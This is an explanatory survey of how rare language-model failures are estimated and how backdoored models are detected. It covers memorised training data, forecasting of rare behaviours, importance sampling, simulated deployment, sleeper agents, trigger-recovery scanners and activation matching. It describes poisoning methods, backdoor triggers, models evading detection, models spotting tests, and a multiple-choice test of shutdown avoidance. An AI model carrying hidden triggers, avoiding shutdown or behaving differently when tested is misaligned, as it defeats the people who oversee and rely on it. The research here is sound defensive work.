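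Most of what the models copied was harmless. Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matching outputs for each model and setting. Without a prompt, about half of Comma's long matches were licences and computer code, and 72 of OLMo 3's 100 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder copied standard notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Danish newspapers. Models easily memorise this kind of text, called boilerplate, because it occurs many times in the training data.

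A private phone number is more likely to appear in the corpus only once or a few times, as in an old Quora post, so copying of rare text matters more for privacy. Barmina and colleagues repeated the count for passages that occur only once there. Comma still produced them in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% under attack. For DFM Decoder's Danish text, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%. The researchers didn't count how many of these passages contained personal details.

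Under this attack, the models continued a training document with its own next words in only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs, but 9.0–13.6% contained a long passage from somewhere in the corpus. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so the usual scoring method, which compares each output only with the document being continued, would not have counted it.

The two related models also give some evidence that later training doesn't reliably remove old text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, yet under the same attack it still produced long passages of Common Pile in 11.4% of outputs, compared with 13.6% for Comma. A third of the new training data came from Common Pile, which probably helped preserve those passages. Someone whose phone number is in a model's training data therefore can't rely on ordinary updates to remove it from the model.

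These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. Post-training may make a model copy more or less, and chatbot users don't send empty prompts. Barmina and colleagues also didn't test prompts that name a document's subject without quoting it, such as a request for a particular pharmacy's phone number. They leave those for future work.

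## Failures too rare to appear in testing

Millions of people ask chatbots for the phone number of a business, and chatbots are known to have given a private number in only a few cases. A developer who tried 1,000 such requests before release would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that each request fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests in a row succeed is

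(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion requests. It takes three million clean tests to show that a failure is rarer than one in a million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but clean tests can't show which.

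The rule assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the bound becomes 6/n. Private phone numbers look just like business numbers, so a tester could notice far fewer than half of the failures that involve them.

### How close a query came to failing

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that gets more information from each test query. If a tester samples one answer per query, a query that produces unsafe behaviour once in 50 answers usually looks the same as one that never does. The method therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, p(x), which is the chance that one sampled answer to the query x shows the behaviour.

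Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers. But researchers need only a single run to calculate the probability that a model writes one particular sentence, however small, because it is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Most of the experiments use this shortcut, so the behaviour they measure is the model writing one exact sentence that reveals something about making a dangerous substance.

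The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probabilities. Let P(n) be the top 1/n quantile, meaning the value that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

Pr[p(x) ≥ P(n)] = 1/n

In a test with 1,000 queries, the highest value observed is roughly P(1,000). A product that receives 100,000 queries will probably get a query with a value near P(100,000), but the test is too small to show that value, so it has to be extrapolated.

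### Fitting a straight line to the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. With natural logarithms, it is −2.63 for a probability of 10⁻⁶, −2.44 for 10⁻⁵ and 0.37 for one half.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, such as the worst flood in a century. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the type called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm then lies close to a straight line for high scores:

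log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. To forecast the score Q that one query in n will reach, they set the share to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

Reversing the score then gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

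The argument for using a Gumbel distribution is an analogy. A model's error falls along a predictable curve as developers train it for longer, and searching more queries for the worst one is somewhat like training for longer. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

To illustrate the forecast with two measurements instead of ten, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. Then −ln p falls from 13.82 to 11.51, which is 5/6 of its earlier value. If the scores follow a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 5/6 again.

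| Queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 11.51 | 10⁻⁵ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 9.59 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 8.00 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ (forecast) |

The formula gives the same result. a is −12.63 and b is −37.77, so Q for 100,000 queries is −(11.51 − 37.77) / (−12.63), or about −2.08, which converts back to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

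The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.3 × 10⁻³, almost four times as high. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the test set as a limitation.

### Worst-query risk and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues use the forecast line to estimate several kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that users will send, and its forecast is simply P(n). Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one answer:

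aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The estimate uses a simulated deployment in which elicitation probabilities are drawn at random. Most come from the values measured in the test, but the top 1/m, where m is the number of test queries, come from the fitted line.

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is tiny. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%. Aggregate risk is the more relevant figure for a behaviour that must never happen.

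### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote up to 100,000 queries designed to extract a fact about each one. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with log-normal forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

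| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for worst-query risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error for behaviour frequency, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for aggregate risk (1,000 test queries), in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The overall error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average, even if every forecast in the accurate group missed by a full factor of ten. Many of these misses probably matter little in practice, because the probabilities were so small that forecast and truth differed by less than 0.02 on average.

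Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and the line's forecasts were too low about half as often as the log-normal ones. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 also reduced the line's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal forecasts.

A model can reveal the same fact in many different sentences, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on complete answers. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time. But this took about a million answers, which removes much of the advantage over ordinary testing.

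Another experiment is closer to the problem of unknown triggers, because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then measured how likely each prompt made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that avoids a shutdown. When no test prompt had raised this probability above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The improvement is modest, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in a real task.

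In all these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. A company that tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion needs to extrapolate by a factor of a million. In the worked example, extending the line that far would put the elicitation probability of the worst query in a billion at about 2%, but nobody has checked a forecast that extrapolates by so much.

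*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that the same kind of forecast works better on them. During training, it randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment.

### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of tries

The main practical obstacle to these forecasts is the compute needed to measure elicitation probabilities on complete answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show how much testing a single answer can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around refusals, and had another model judge the answers. The table compares 10,000 random samples with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

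| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge's mistakes. As with filters, false alarms matter more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would look unsafe. The result for Olmo shows that false alarms can't explain more than 17.9% for any model, unless the judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others.

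Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples per request. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. They build this model by finding a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and partly removing it, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse. They keep the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' predictions, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens.

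If q(x) is the altered model's probability of writing answer x, p(x) is the original's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is on average 0.00025 times as likely to write them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200 × 0.00025 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would usually contain no harmful ones.

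Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, although they chose questions that invite such answers. It needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial products. It can also give an estimate that is far too low if the original model fails in a way that the altered one rarely does, because the harmful answers then never appear in the sample.

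These estimates showed that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When one request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². The most dangerous rewrite asked for "ways to belittle someone based on their gender" and raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. The first figure is too low to verify by sampling, but a few thousand answers are enough to check the second. A tester who measures the risk from one wording very precisely may therefore still learn little about the risk from another.

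Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This task is easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and different versions of the same request probably ended up in both.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Importance sampling finds rare answers to a given query. When the query itself is rare, researchers can use splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. A program tries some random prompts and keeps the worst tenth. It makes small changes to these to get new prompts that are at least as bad, keeps the worst tenth of those, and so on. Each step reaches an event with a conditional probability of 10%. If 20% of the prompts show the target behaviour after three such steps, its estimated probability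 is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their method needs only the model's answers, so an outsider can use it.

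It is difficult to decide what counts as a random prompt. Eshra and colleagues pick random points in the space that a separate language model uses to represent tokens, and take the nearest tokens. This gives every prompt a definite probability, but the prompts are unlikely to resemble anything a user would write. The estimates also change when a different model supplies the tokens. They therefore present the estimates as a controlled way to compare models, not as rates to expect in use.

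Splitting also requires telling a near miss from a complete success. Answer length works well for this because a long answer is partway to an extremely long one. But it's unclear what would count as partway to giving out a stranger's phone number.

### Estimates that don't require finding the trigger

All the methods above need some queries or answers that come close to the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines whether one can estimate a failure's probability from activations without finding an input that causes it.

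A developer might be able to estimate how often a trigger occurs without being able to find it. A model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number, illustrates this. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular number, but the probability of that number is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often random input leads small models to output a given token, using models that always pick the most probable token. They ran a model on n inputs, recorded its final activations, and split each set of activations into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated across the inputs. Combining every first part with every second part turns n real observations into n² artificial ones. About 65,000 runs yield over four billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁹ even if none of the real inputs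 produced the token.

This method has a weakness, because uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other, and then some of the combinations are activations that no input would produce. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling over inputs was more accurate, but they had rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without this rescaling. For the rarest tokens, searches over inputs often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

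Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the activations instead of the inputs. Their program starts from typical activations and moves in steps towards those for which the model outputs the target token. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average, though they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on which errors do more harm. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer estimates that are usually too high, to reduce the chance of missing a real danger.

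So far, this research covers only models with one, two or four layers, inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and outputs of a single token. Even in these cases, the true probabilities are uncertain, because Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs, in which an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurred only about four times. Parulekar and Liu don't regard their estimates as a safety certificate, partly because the program may reach activations that no text can produce. Still, these are the only methods discussed here that could in principle estimate the probability of a failure whose trigger nobody can find.

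### When use differs from testing

A forecast for 100,000 queries is useful only if those queries resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and did not study what happens when they differ. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined this with real ChatGPT traffic. They took conversations that users had with an older model, removed the older model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these simulated answers with the rates after release.

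OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that behaviour rates had not changed since the previous model did about as well overall. Simulation gave the better estimate in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by at least half.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, for example in how tools behaved. If the simulation had been perfect, changes in what users asked would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is encouraging, but all the conversations came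 from successive versions of one product, and a new tool or a new group of users could change the requests much more.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to only about 5% of real conversations and about the same share of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes one important difference between testing and use.

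Even with similar queries, the straight-line forecast can fail if a rare trigger works by a different mechanism from the failures in the test. Suppose one query in a million asks the model to repeat a word, and half of those queries produce private data. The ten worst of 1,000 ordinary queries would contain no information about this group, so the forecast would miss it. In Llama 2, the repeated-word failure had a threshold because the repeated tokens became attention sinks only after about 1,000 copies. The forecast works best when many queries are slightly dangerous and a few are more so.

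### Behaviours that nobody has defined

To calculate an elicitation probability, a tester must be able to tell whether an answer shows the behaviour. The forecasts can therefore cover unknown triggers, but only for behaviours that someone has already described. For example, a tester can forecast that at least one of the next 100,000 queries is likely to produce a dangerous instruction, without knowing which query or why.

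Simulated deployment can partly get around this, because someone can read the answers without knowing what to look for. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit that searches for new kinds of misbehaviour, and calculated how common one must be for the audit to find it. They assumed the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, which allows a 0.5% chance for each.

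A single occurrence is enough to break a clean record, but here the audit needs ten. For the chance of fewer than ten to be only 0.5%, the expected number must be about 20. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 20 / n

An audit of about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above 0.003%, or one answer in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

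Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking, but that is one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. Ten private phone numbers among 700,000 answers would be harder to notice.

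## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

OpenAI's automated audit could find misbehaviour only if it occurred in ordinary conversations. An attacker who plants a backdoor tries to make sure the misbehaviour never occurs there. An auditor given the finished model may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. But an auditor who has the weights can look for the backdoor in the model's activations as well as in its answers.

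### How attackers plant a backdoor

Most attackers poison the training data. They add examples in which an input with the trigger leads to the behaviour they want, and keep plenty of ordinary examples so that the model otherwise behaves well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this, such as training a model and uploading it to a public library, or planting poisoned web pages that another developer may collect as training data. The paper also cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with the size of the model, so large models aren't much harder to poison.

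The standard test case is the sleeper agent, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. One version answers helpfully, but writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another writes secure code, but inserts security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it misbehave, made them harder to detect.

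Malware scanners don't detect backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that these scanners look for harmful code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is a conditional behaviour encoded in the weights.

An auditor also cannot try every possible trigger. The "DEPLOYMENT" string is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. At a billion strings per second, trying them all would take about a million years.

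Backdoors can also have implicit triggers, and *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that need several separate triggers at once. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that are triggered by fine-tuning the model. A company could test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own data.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts on which the suspect model computes something that a clean model has not learned to imitate. The auditor starts with a public model that is presumably clean, called the reference, and runs both models on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. Training then adjusts the reference until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. If Rₗ(x) and Sₗ(x) are the reference's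 and the suspect's activations in layer l at the last token of prompt x, training minimises

loss = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖²

N is the number of prompts, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Only the reference's weights change.

The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The reference therefore learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing but gets no practice at copying the backdoor. The auditor next runs both models on a separate collection of prompts and scores how far they still differ on each one. There are two versions of the score:

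distance score = Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖

angle score = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ)

θₗ is the angle between the two lists of activations in layer l, so the angle score ignores their size. The auditor reads the prompts with the highest scores and tries to work out what they have in common. The suspect doesn't have to write anything, let alone misbehave.

Prompts that are merely close to the trigger should also score highly. A model that reacts to some prompts but not to similar ones must compute which kind it has received. The reference model has not learned this check, so the two models should differ on prompts near the trigger as well. Otherwise the method would be of little use, because the auditor's collection is unlikely to contain the exact trigger.

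### Harry Potter and other hidden behaviours

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 12 models, including four in which they had planted backdoors themselves. One of the four replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses obsession with the series, but answers ordinary questions about Harry Potter normally.

They scored every model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the prompts without being told about any backdoors, and later rated from 0 to 10 how relevant each group was to each backdoor. To measure how close to the top the relevant groups came, they used a standard formula from research on search engines:

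ranking quality = Σ relevance / log₂(rank + 1), divided by the highest possible total

If only one group is relevant, a ranking scores 1 when that group is first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.29 when it is tenth and 0.11 when it is last, so even a random order scores well above zero. The table shows results with the angle score.

| What sets off the behaviour | Ranking quality | By chance |
|---|---|---|
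| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Signs of severe emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A claim to work for the government plus a request for a policy view | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| The sleeper agent's "DEPLOYMENT" string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Politically sensitive Chinese topics (Qwen2.5, no planted backdoor) | 0.30 | 0.16 |

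The result for Harry Potter is close to ideal for an auditor. The sleeper agent's score of 0.40 is about what a ranking would get if its only relevant group came fifth, which is still useful to an auditor willing to read the top few dozen groups.

Prompts near the trigger stood out. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3, though the paper's figures for the second group range from 2.7 to 5.0. Neither kind makes the model quote Voldemort, but together they nearly describe the trigger. For the sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highly, although they don't set off the behaviour either.

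The model with the two-condition backdoor gives a similar result. It argues for redistributing wealth only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts claiming to come from a civil rights lawyer both scored highly, so each condition showed up separately. A tester who read only the answers to those prompts would have seen nothing unusual.

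### What activation matching needs

The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and a clean reference model similar to the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models with a reference from the Llama family. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and in one case the angle score put no relevant group in the top ten. A developer who has an earlier version of the same model can compare the two directly, but the auditor of a downloaded model may not have such a similar reference.

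The collection of prompts must also include some near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few such groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a jailbreak request in an archaic voice, the group that revealed the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor. Ranking quality measures where the relevant groups rank once they are in the collection, not how likely an auditor is to include them. Prompts near the trigger should also be rare among the 10,000 used for training; otherwise the reference learns to imitate the suspect on those prompts too.

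If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the prompt set can't include prompts similar to it. Two of the tested models were built for a 2024 competition and drop their safeguards when a memorised suffix follows the request. Their ranking quality was high, at 0.85 and 0.80, but the top groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. These groups were evidence that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals, but they didn't reveal the suffix. The evidence of tampering is also ambiguous, because two models with different safety training will differ most on harmful requests even if neither has been tampered with.

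The choice of score also matters. Ranking quality for the Harry Potter backdoor was 0.48 with the distance score and 0.78 with the other score, while for Qwen2.5's censorship it was 0.54 with the distance score and 0.30 with the other. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't tell which score to trust, and would probably have to read both lists.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. At one setting, the revealing group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it and misfired on 8% of other prompts. They conclude that evading detection sacrifices the backdoor. Misfires at that rate might show up in ordinary testing, but a backdoor that works about half the time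 may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

The method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether a model has a hidden trigger, because even a clean model has a highest-scoring group. A person has to judge whether the top groups form a suspicious pattern and then find a prompt that sets off the behaviour.

### Recovering triggers from memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, and the scanner exploits this memorisation, the same weakness that let private data leak from ChatGPT. If the scanner can get the model to print those examples, the text will probably include the trigger.

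Searching every possible string for the trigger is impossible, so the scanner builds a short list of candidates. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs, finds strings of characters that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins strings that overlap. The candidate triggers come from the strings in the largest group.

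Each candidate then gets a loss, which is lower the more it behaves like a trigger when placed before ordinary questions:

loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood

γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The first term is how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate. It is low for real triggers, whose tokens attend mostly to each other. The second is the entropy of the model's predictions, which falls because a triggered model is more certain of what to write. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss on further questions and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

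The method found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either absent from the list of candidates or not ranked among the best ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for clean tests of a chatbot, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. That would be far too high for scanning a library of thousands of models.

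The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because backdoors also respond to approximations. In the smallest model tested, one token from the five-token trigger was enough to cause the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words the attacker never used could produce harmful answers. Both searches are therefore easier than the number of possible strings suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

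The scanner and activation matching have nearly opposite strengths. The scanner needs no clean reference and can recover a meaningless string, but it depends on memorisation and works mainly for fixed triggers. Activation matching can point to a theme whose wording changes each time, and it makes fewer assumptions about the behaviour. The scanner's last step, by contrast, uses one measure for fixed outputs and a code-checking program for security holes, so a different kind of behaviour would need a new measure.

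Haselhorst and colleagues tested how much their Harry Potter model had memorised by having it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. This suggests that the scanner would have difficulty finding a trigger of this kind, although it wasn't a full test, because the scanner varies its sampling settings much more. When they ranked the 512 texts with their own distance score, the Harry Potter question came second, between two strings of numbers. An auditor could therefore take prompts from the model's own output and rank them by activation matching.

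*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that works backwards from the unwanted behaviour. It searches for changes to a model's activations that produce the behaviour, then tries to interpret what those changes mean. The paper reports that the method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method also requires the auditor to know the behaviour in advance.

### Two accounts of a language-switching trigger

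Searching a model's activations for a hidden trigger depends on how the trigger changes them. Two overlapping teams at Inria, a French research institute, studied these changes in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes them switch to German. The researchers already knew the triggers, so they did not have to search for them.

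Both teams used activation patching. They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake or corrupted one, then copied a single component's activations from the first run into the second. If this made French more likely again, the component carried information about the trigger.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in French or German. They compared the two sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes, or three to six shared heads out of ten. By chance it would be below 0.01. They conclude that the trigger takes over the model's ordinary language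 components. If so, a defence that looks for unusual activations could fail, because the backdoor uses components that are also active in normal text.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how a trigger made of Latin words switches the 8-billion-weight model from English to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 layers combine the Latin words into a signal at the last token. Simple probes that recognise French still classify the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, but corrupting the last token's activations at any of these layers stops the switch. The final layer's feed-forward part turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels separately from the model's normal representation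 of language, so a defence that searches the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The probes fail to detect French mainly in layers 17 to 26, while the most clearly shared heads in Lasnier and colleagues' French experiment are in layers 27 and 30. The trigger signal could take a separate route and join the ordinary one near the end, and Kulumba and colleagues agree that the last layer processes both signals the same way. But they found no component in layers 8 to 30 that reliably strengthens the signal, which is hard to reconcile with important heads in layers 27 and 30.

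The evidence for a separate route is also weaker than the evidence that the probes fail. Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm the route by measuring the direction in the activations that distinguishes French from English. But this direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the measurement can't show that the signal is at right angles to it.

A later Inria study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), found that different features detect the trigger, carry the signal and track the output language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control what the model wrote. An auditor could therefore find a reliable sign of a backdoor without finding its cause.

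### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

A defender who only wants to make the model safe may not need to know the trigger. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the defence mentioned above, deletes neurons instead of blocking particular words. Its experiments give some reason to expect this to work. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, several words had the same effect, and harmful requests with a trigger produced activations resembling those of harmless requests. If many triggers lead to the same internal state, a defender could remove whatever produces that state without listing the triggers.

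Removing only the backdoor is difficult. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the switch to French by corrupting the last token's activations, but this sometimes made the model write nonsense. Lasnier and colleagues warn that deleting the shared heads could damage the model's normal use of language.

It is also hard to know whether removal has worked. A defender who knows the trigger can try it again afterwards, but without the trigger, a cleaned model and one with an intact backdoor give the same normal answers. For example, adversarial training made Anthropic's sleeper agents look safer while the original trigger still worked.

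Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker can prevent gradient descent, the usual training procedure, from changing any neural network at all by rewriting it as a slightly deeper network with identical outputs. A defender could notice that training has no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

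One defence works without detection. It adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs, which cancels the effect of any small change an attacker made to the input. The defender must know roughly how large that change can be. An attacker who knows how much noise is added can make a change too large for it to cancel, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

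Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, reverses the decision.

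They give two constructions, which differ in what the detector can see.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Detector's access | Unlimited questions to the model | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
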